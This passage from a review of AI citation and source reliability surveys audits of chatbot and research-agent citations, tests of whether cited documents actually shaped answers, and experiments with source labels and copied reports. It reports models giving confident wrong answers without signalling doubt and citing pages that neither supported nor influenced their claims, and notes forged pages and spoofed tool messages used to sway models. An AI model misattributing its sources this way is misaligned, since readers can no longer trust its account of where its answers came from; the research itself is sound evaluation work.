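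The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's error rate was 37%, and Grok 3's was 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. Paid tools such as Perplexity Pro answered more queries correctly than their free counterparts but also answered more incorrectly, mainly because they gave definite answers where the free ones declined.

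Some tools found the right article but linked to a copy of it. ChatGPT, for example, cited Yahoo News's republished version of a USA Today article. A copy supports a claim as well as the original does, so the link would pass an audit of whether sources support the claims. But the copy makes it harder to see who did the reporting.

This was an unusual task, since people seldom paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. The staff ran each query only once, and some of the publishers block the tools' software from reading their sites, in which case the tool should have declined to answer. A later audit, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was closer to everyday use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to a companion guide from the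 BBC and EBU, they judged more than 3,000 responses in June and July 2025. The newsletter Popular Information reports that 31% of all responses, and 72% of Gemini's, had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Gemini often attributed a claim to one source but linked to a different one, or to none.

### Does the page state the claim?

By 2026 broken links had become rare, at least in *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models. A program paired each sentence in the reports with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted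 it or didn't mention it.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

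A reader who clicks on a link and glances at the page will usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The figures look similar three years later, but the tasks have become much harder, so the systems may still have improved.

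Letting models search more made their citations less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported 78.6% of its claims. That fell to 45.9% with up to ten calls and 16.7% with up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9% over the same range. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A single search might have settled the argument about Maduro's capture, but a hundred searches would not necessarily produce a more trustworthy answer.

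The scores are probably too low. The topic judge was given at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support judge was given the same extract, it would have missed any fact further down. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. This may lower the scores of longer reports more, which could explain part of the decline with more searching. The team, from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, checked 50 to 100 of the support judgments by hand and adjusted the judge accordingly.

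### Support from an unreliable page

A page can state a claim clearly and still be a bad reason to believe it. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined how credible the cited pages are. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They worded each claim in six ways, three as a user who wanted to verify it and three as a user who already believed it.

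Using published ratings of about 8,000 websites, the team classed 86.3% of Perplexity's rated sources as credible and 0.7% as having low credibility. For GPT-5 the figures were 71.4% and 2.0%. GPT-5 also cited more sources per conversation, about 20 compared with Perplexity's six, so 15% of its conversations cited at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% of Perplexity's. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Whether the user sounded skeptical or convinced made little difference, but GPT-5's thinking mode raised its share of credible sources from 69.8% to 85.8%.

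An assistant may cite a propaganda site to rebut it, and counting the websites cited can't distinguish this from repeating the site's claims. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also designed a method that breaks each answer into single statements and checks whether a credible or a non-credible source supports each one. It is still uncommon to check both support and source credibility. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark for research agents that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

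### After a correction appears

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots answer. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check on it, and asked again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

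After fact checks were published, the models corrected some mistakes but repeated others. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, and all three corrected themselves once the fact check was online. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, while another Gemini model and Grok used the fact check to get it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept making the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated when only the caption was wrong. Grok dropped a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani after the fact check, but then said he was not mayor of New York, which was wrong.

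The list doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out the questions that the models answered correctly. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Most of the fact checks were presumably online by then, so the retest suggests that Google's consumer product picks up corrections. It doesn't show how the product would have answered before they appeared.

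A model that repeats a false claim after the correction may not have searched, may have searched without finding the correction, or may have found the correction and rejected it. Only the last case resembles a refutation loop, and Full Fact's record doesn't distinguish between the three.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests that models fail to find the correction. Researchers gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles along with each claim. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. But a summary of a fact check is unusually easy to use because it normally includes the verdict, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would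 treat a plain news report that contradicts what it learned in training.

Other tests in 2026 found fewer problems. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the models sometimes presented outdated information as current and were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources.

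### Planting words in the wrong document

All these audits compare an answer with the page it cites, so they can't show whether the model used the page or wrote the answer from its weights and then looked for something to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a critical but unverified assumption that cited documents influenced the answer.

Wallat and colleagues tested this assumption on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They used 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and one example shows the method:

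1. The model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, and cited two passages.
2. The team added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. It gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon passage as well.

The Nixon passage says nothing about *Rocky*, so the model seems to have cited it because it contained a matching name. The team planted words in three kinds of passage:

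| Passage that received the planted words | Times the model cited it for the same statement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another subject | 116 of 936 | 12% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for a different statement | 290 of 525 | 55% |

The paper summarizes this as "up to 57% of citations" being unfaithful. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited in the variant where it did so most often, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The figure also excludes about a third of the cases, in which the model no longer produced the original statement. If those counted as cases where the model did not cite the altered passage, the share would be 39%.

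Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. Given only the altered passage, Command R+ reproduced the statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when given passages it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most of the altered passages were poor sources. But even with the passages it had cited, the model failed to reproduce its statement more than half the time, so any test that compares two of its answers will be rough.

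Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. When they asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model named Ledger again but cited the cartoon, although the article about him was still in its input.

This happened in 14.0% of cases on questions from the same collection, far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found. The citation format may explain part of the difference. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement and could add another, as it did with Nixon. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the planted passage only by dropping the real source. The models also differ, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the planted words did not reappear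 in the answer.

They also found that a careless version of this test can be badly misleading. When they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79–90% of cases. This isn't evidence that the planted words caused the citations, because the figure was 100% without them, as they had selected passages that the model cited.

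Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The planted words misled these agents about as often as they misled the original model. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points.

A planted name shows that a model sometimes selects its citation by matching words, but not that the answer came from the model's weights. Qwen could have drawn on the right article about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number. Testing where the answer came from requires changing the cited passage, and Wallat and colleagues left that test to later work.

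### Removing and altering a passage

Recall the two models that name Ana Ruiz as mayor of Eastmere and cite the town council's notice. One of them learned her name in training, and the other learned that Paul Dent was mayor. The answers are the same until somebody changes the notice:

| Input | Model with Ruiz in its weights | Model with Dent in its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice as published | Ruiz, citing the notice | Ruiz, citing the notice |
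| Notice removed | Ruiz | Dent |
| Notice altered to name Lena Moss | Ruiz, citing the notice | Moss, citing the notice |

In the first row, the notice supports both answers. The other rows show that the notice did not influence the model with Ruiz in its weights, so that model passes the support test but not the influence test.

Removal and alteration can also give different results. Suppose a third model has Ruiz in its weights but would switch to Moss if the notice named her. Removing the notice doesn't change the answer, because the model can fall back on its weights, but altering the notice does. Many models behave like this, judging by how often they gave up correct answers in ClashEval. Removal tests whether the model needed the document, so alteration is more useful for somebody who wants the answer to change when the facts do.

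An answer usually rests on many passages, and removing them one at a time is slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once. Their program deletes a random selection of sentences from the input, calculates the probability that the model would still write the same response, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits the formula

log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

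Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays in the input and 0 if it is deleted, and f(v) is the probability of the original response given the sentences that stay. The constant b is the fitted value when every sentence is deleted, and each weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because usually only a few sentences matter. In one question-answering test, 95% of statements had at most six input sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more, even though some inputs contained hundreds of sentences.

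A source sentence can influence an answer without supporting it. In one example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, received a 98-sentence Wikipedia article and a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. With only 32 random deletions, ContextCite traced the response mainly to two sentences, with weights of 58.1 and 33.9. The next highest weight was about 3. One of the two sentences gives monthly average temperatures at McMurdo Station, from −26°C in August to −3°C in January. The model misread it and wrote that temperatures there range from −26°C to −3°C in January. A search for supporting passages might have found nothing, whereas ContextCite leads a reader to the misread sentence.

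Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the weights to find pages that an attacker had planted to control a response. But the method needs the probability of a given response, which chatbot users can't see, and it has to run the model dozens of times.

Random deletion also handles duplicates better. Suppose two news sites reprint the council's notice and either copy is enough for the model to name Ruiz. A test that removes one document at a time would give both copies an influence of zero, because the other copy always remains. Random deletion sometimes removes both, so an ordinary least-squares fit would give each copy half of the full effect. This is reasonable if the copies are treated as separate pages, but a reader would still need their provenance to learn that both rest on a single notice.

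### A clean citation with seven uncited influences

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) compared citations with the effect of removing documents. They gave a small, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model questions that require facts from more than one document. One question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents it should have, so a check of its citations gave a perfect score.

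The program then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and generated the answer again. It measured the influence of document i as

φᵢ = 0.8Δa + 0.2Δc

where Δa is the difference in wording between the old and new answers, from 0 for the same words to 1 for no words in common, and Δc is the same measure for the citations. By this measure one of the two cited documents had little influence. Seven documents that the model did not cite had more. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have strengthened the pattern "American" in the model's output.

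The example illustrates how a citation list can omit what affected an answer, but it is weak evidence that this happened here. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a possible 1. With ten documents, the lowest score must have been at least 0.65, so removing even the "little influence" document changed the wording a lot. The program labelled a document influential if it scored at or above the median for that question, which makes at least half of the documents influential almost by definition. Removing any document may only have changed how the small model phrased its answer. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge that their measure is a stand-in for the change in the model's probabilities, which their software could not access.

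They also ran the model on 7,405 questions without the removal step. Including that step would have taken about eleven times as many runs. The model gave the right answer 53.5% of the time, while its citations scored an average of 71.6% for matching the correct documents. It was evidently better at picking out the right documents than at answering from them, so a good citation score doesn't guarantee good answers.

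### When support is not enough

Someone who opens the council's notice and reads that Ruiz is mayor has good reason to believe it, and it hardly matters to them whether the model took her name from the notice or from its weights. Similarly, a doctor who remembers a dose and then looks up a reference for it hasn't misled anyone. In cases like these, a reader seems to need only a document that supports the answer, whether or not it influenced the answer.

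This is mostly right for a single answer whose reader checks the link. The check also catches some later failures. If Ruiz loses an election and a model cites the council's new notice while still naming her, anyone who opens the notice will see the mistake. But many readers don't open every link. According to a BBC News report quoted by CJR, audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

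Opening the link doesn't help if the model has chosen a page that agrees with its old answer. The web still contains many accurate reports from before January 2026 that call Maduro president of Venezuela. A model that decides on its answer first could cite one of them and leave out the reports of his capture. The link would work and the page, perhaps from an excellent newspaper, would state the claim, so an audit that compared only the claim with the page would pass it. A reader who checked the date might become suspicious. This is a realistic worry because Xie found that models favor evidence matching their memory when they are shown both sides.

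Influence matters even more to the people who maintain the documents. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers questions about doses and cites the hospital's guidelines. As long as the guidelines agree with what the model learned in training, the model can ignore them and still score perfectly on support. The problem appears only when the hospital changes a dose, which is when it most needs the assistant to follow the guidelines. Staff could find out earlier by changing some doses in a test copy of the guidelines and asking the same questions again. The changes would need to be plausible, since models are more likely to reject a figure that looks like a misprint.

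Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from its weights should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Omitting the citation would deprive the reader of a page that may well support the claim. If the system can tell that it found the page after forming the answer, it might be better to keep the link and label it that way. A label written by the model would need the same tests as the citation, because it may not match how the model produced the answer.

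Making answers more sensitive to documents also makes it easier for forged documents to mislead the model. If somebody forges a council notice naming Lena Moss, and the model changes its answer to Moss and cites the notice, the citation passes both tests, because the forgery supports the claim and did shape the answer.

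## Experiments with source labels and disagreeing sources

A model could in principle discount a forged notice like the one naming Lena Moss if its input identified the publisher. A *source label* is text attached to a document, stating the document's publisher, author, date or reliability. The clearest experiments on these labels give a model two conflicting documents and vary only their labels.

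### The same claim under different names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, started with 373 invented people, buildings, organizations and other things, each described by a table of facts. They replaced one fact at a time with an equally plausible one, such as a budget changed by up to 20%, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The 13 open-weight models they tested could not settle these conflicts from memory, because the facts were invented.

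The team invented the sources too. One table might come from the civil registry of a fictional town and the other from a newspaper, a private person or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. A model's response to a real name like the BBC would depend on what it had learned about the BBC, while its response to an invented name mostly shows how it treats that type of source.

Each model answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed fact, once without labels and once with them. The measure is the change in the probability of one answer, A:

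source preference = P(A | tables with labels) − P(A | tables without labels)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 without labels, and 0.70 when A is labeled as coming from a newspaper and the rival answer as coming from a social media user. The preference for the newspaper is the difference, 0.15, which excludes any preference for the content of A itself. The team also showed every pair in both orders, since models often favor whichever option comes first.

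All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred both governments and newspapers to both private persons and social media users, and governments ranked first overall, with newspapers second. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. They had no information about which table was right, but when "Can't be answered" was added as an option, eight of the 13 gave it a probability below 10% on the unlabelled tables.

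Schuster and colleagues don't present this ranking as correct. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda, so an individual can reasonably outrank an institution.

Labels may also matter less on real web pages. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes earlier work in which models mostly followed the page most relevant to the question and largely ignored its source. The two findings are compatible because Schuster and colleagues made their tables equally relevant and identical in style, which left the models little except the label to choose by.

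### Repetition against reputation

The team then tested conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, the type of source the models trusted least, and gave the users' claim extra weight in three ways.

| How the users' version appeared | Copies of the table | Different users | Average shift caused by the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table credited to two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |
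| The same table twice, from one user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

Attributing the table to a second user barely changed the models' preferences when the table appeared only once, even though a second user is at least some new evidence. Repeating the table had almost as much effect when the second copy came from the same user, which adds no evidence, as when it came from a different one. In both settings with two copies, all 13 models preferred the social media version to the government's. They were evidently responding to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people had posted it.

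Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore mere repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when governments and social media disagreed. The training examples had featured only newspapers and private persons, so what the model learned generalized to other kinds of sources.

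These tables were word-for-word duplicates, which ordinary software could have deleted. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) generated questions on 95 subjects, from cardiology to folklore, took the most relevant paragraph from each web page that a search returned, and kept the 1,635 questions with conflicting evidence. According to the summary in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, paraphrases of one document flipped a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents did. Software that deletes identical text would not remove these paraphrases.

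### Three articles, one reporter

Suppose a news agency's reporter writes that Ana Ruiz has resigned as mayor of Eastmere, and three newspapers reprint the story. A radio reporter who was at the town hall says Ruiz has not resigned. A search returns the three reprints and the radio report. Each reporter is right 80% of the time, and without these reports it would seem equally likely that Ruiz had or had not resigned.

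One independent report multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A model that treats the three articles as independent multiplies the odds of a resignation by 4 three times and divides by 4 once for the radio report. The resulting odds are 16 to 1.

But a newspaper that reprints agency stories without checking them was equally likely to reprint this one whether or not it was true. If that probability is q, then given the agency's story, each reprint multiplies the odds by q/q = 1, which doesn't change them. The agency's and the radio station's reports cancel out, so the odds are even.

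| How the three articles count | Chance of a resignation, if the radio reporter is right 80% of the time | The same, if the radio reporter is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| As three independent reports | 94% | 88% |
| As one report | 50% | 31% |

The mistake reverses the conclusion in the second column. A record of where each article came from would prevent this mistake. Giving only the newspapers' names would make it worse, because the articles would look like they came from three separate sources.

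Reprints can carry a little information. If each editor independently checks the story, and would print it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false, the three reprints together multiply the odds that it is true by about 1.4. One more reporter would raise the odds much more.

Copying on this scale is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicates and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many matching articles would have been missing from it. Of 150 matched pairs the team labelled, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

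### Telling a model that the reports are copies

Metales and colleagues then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows how often the models accepted false ones.

| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
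| The same, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| The same, with a table listing each report's original source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Copies strongly persuaded the two smaller models, and the note did not reliably counteract this. The rise for the two Gemini models was too small to be statistically significant.

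Gemini 2.5 Pro made the best use of provenance, but it overcorrected. Three copies of a story provide about as much evidence as one, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%, but acceptance fell to zero. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note would have stopped Gemini from accepting true claims as well. The overcorrection looks milder when Gemini could also answer "Unsure", because it gave that answer for every claim that came with the note. Even then, it should have treated those claims about the same as any other claim with one source.

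Recent models can make a similar mistake when they follow an instruction perfectly. For Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, the starting point is that reports from one source can be anything from independent to identical. They quote a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors, in which k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

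independent ones. Three reports are worth 3 if ρ is 0, 1.5 if ρ is 0.5, and 1 if they are copies.

Their own test used yes-or-no questions in which two sources gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. This let the team calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give. They then added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source, which is a common remedy for double counting.

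When the reports were actually independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

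A publisher's name is not enough to decide how much a second report adds, because two AP reporters in different cities may have seen different things, and two newspapers may have printed the same text. In the Maduro conversation, ChatGPT had some reason to suspect that a single forger had made the BBC, AP and Al Jazeera pages. If the pages were real, though, it treated reporting from several news organizations as one source.

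Software can also remove the copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and kept one report from each group of copies. For plain copies, the share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. A detector based on shared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second detector, which checks whether a report contains any new names, caught most rewrites, but when the rewriter also invented some details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. Neither detector helps against outlets that agree on a lie and each write their own version.

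### Recognizing the better source and using it

A model may correctly judge which source is more reliable but not use that judgment when choosing between their claims. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured the judgment and its use separately. The prompts described two observers who disagreed and how often each had been right before. One request asked the model which observer had the better record. Another asked it to choose between their claims, and the researchers checked whether its choice changed when the observers swapped records. They also varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

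| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice when the records swapped | Change in choice with independence of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
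| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could read the records, but their use of them ranged from relying on them entirely to ignoring them. These choices have no right answer, so the table doesn't rank the models. GPT-6 Sol may have ignored independence because it always sided with the source with the better record, so independence couldn't change its choice. A label that decides one model's answer may have no effect on another's. But adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the evidence made two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the records.

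*LaunderBench* (2026) tested whether twelve models could tell first-hand testimony from hearsay. Four did so perfectly, while small open models labelled nearly everything hearsay.

*The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy) uses sources that differ much more obviously. To build it, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the forums Reddit and 4chan, fan fiction, and rambling texts with no author. Each document came with a matching web address. In one example, a Britannica-style article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls it as $9.5 billion.

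The experiments used three tasks, and every prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good source, if any, was Britannica.

| Task | Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that only the story covers | Didn't decline to answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
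| Answer a question on which the story contradicts Britannica | Didn't give Britannica's answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a factual summary from both | Used the story | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The reasoning models mostly picked the encyclopedia over the story when they had both. When the story was the only source, almost every model repeated its figure as fact. The second result is more worrying for a search tool, because a search on an obscure question may well return only bad pages.

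Writing at length also made models less cautious. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story only if another document supported it. No other document did, but the model mentioned grants in general terms in its draft, then named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story, in its final summary.

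The scoring can be harsh, because the test counts "I don't know" as an error. In a version with real news articles, the team planted contradictory trivia, such as the color of Colin Powell's shirt, in 150 pairs of articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it seldom gave the unreliable site's answer. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

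### Labels that mislead

Relying more on labels has its own risks. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that searched and chose items for a user in three domains. When one item came from a source the model preferred and its rival came from a disfavored source, the model chose the first item about two thirds of the time, even though it met one requirement fewer. Putting a preferred source's name on an item made the models choose it more often. Supplying information that was missing from the listings reduced the effect, which suggests that models partly use the source to infer what a listing leaves out.

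*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that large models strongly prefer some real news outlets, journals and shops over others, and that these preferences are similar across models. Asking a second chatbot may therefore not correct the first one's bias towards a famous name.

Source labels can also be forged. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a text's claimed origin, its position in the conversation, and an origin verified by something outside the text. If a user could have typed the same characters that a search tool would return, it is impossible to tell from the characters alone whether the user or the tool produced the message. Anyone who can write such a message gets whatever extra trust the model gives to the tool. The remedy is a check outside the conversation, such as a cryptographic code that the tool attaches and the user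 cannot compute.

### Fact-checking with mixed evidence

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 611 real claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among the top ten Google results. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that he was taking legal action over the story.

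A majority vote among the retrieved passages was right about 80% of the time, about the same as a program that always answered "no", because 486 of the 611 claims were false. Ge and colleagues therefore also report a macro F1 score, which gives true and false claims equal weight. The majority vote scored only 46 out of 100 on that measure.

The experiments used ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check at different points in the pipeline. These are the F1 scores for two of the models when they answered directly.

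| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from outlets with low credibility | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages by credibility as well as relevance | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put a description of each outlet next to its passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Adding a description of the source to the prompt helped by about two points. Ranking by credibility hurt, probably because a reputable outlet doesn't always have the passage that settles the matter. Removing pages made almost no difference, and it can delete the false story that a correction refers to. The descriptions didn't help people much either. Four researchers who judged a small sample of the claims were right about half the time with or without them.

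These gains are small given that the ratings came from experts. A rating describes an outlet's general record, not whether a particular report is true. The BBC's denial in the Pogba case was convincing largely because it quoted Pogba, who was in a position to know.

### When the sources cannot all be right

If one document states that Ruiz has resigned and another states that she has not, an answer that asserts both contradicts itself, however well the sources are labeled. Leaving one document uncited hides the disagreement without resolving it.

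A set of documents can be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict. Suppose one page states that the library opened on Saturday, another that Ruiz cut the ribbon at the opening, and a third that Ruiz spent Saturday abroad. An answer can consistently assert any two of these claims, but not all three.

The way out is to attribute each claim to its source. Write A(D, p) for "document D states that p". Then

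A(D₁, p) and A(D₂, not p)

can both be true, because a document can state something false. "The agency reports that Ruiz has resigned, and the radio station reports that she has not" is consistent, and both documents support it. It has the form "According to P, s" that Rashkin and colleagues used to define support.

But this response doesn't answer the user's question about whether Ruiz is still mayor. Going from A(D₁, p) to p requires another premise, such as "D₁ is reliable about this", and nobody can accept that premise for both documents here. Support for it has to come from somewhere else, and provenance is one of the few options. If the record shows that the agency's reporter relied on a rumor while the radio reporter spoke to Ruiz, the model can reasonably answer that she is still mayor and mention the other report.

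Dates can be more useful than source reputations because they sometimes show that two sources don't contradict each other. For example, "Maduro is president", from 2025, and "Maduro is in US custody", from January 2026, can both be true because they describe different times, so one answer can include both.

### Outdated, disputed or false

Different kinds of disagreement therefore need different answers, and *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the expected answer for each kind. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators labelled the type of conflict in each set of results, and a third reviewed the labels. The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in thinking mode, answered in the expected way.

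| Type of conflict | Questions | Expected answer | Standard prompt | Prompt that stated the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information (62) or misinformation (5) | 67 | Give the current answer, or disregard the false source | 74.2% | 80.3% |

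One question is how many people have visited the International Space Station. The expected answer gives 279 as of March 2024, and may add that older pages have lower figures. An answer that presented 258 and "over 260" as competing views failed, although it cited a source for each number. Attributing every claim to its source restores consistency, but it is the wrong response to an outdated page because it presents a settled matter as a debate.

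Knowing the type of conflict helped most with disputed questions, where the model otherwise tended to present one side. It helped least with outdated pages and misinformation, where the six-point gain amounts to about four questions. Models often hedged between outdated and current figures. A language model assigned the scores, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 answers.

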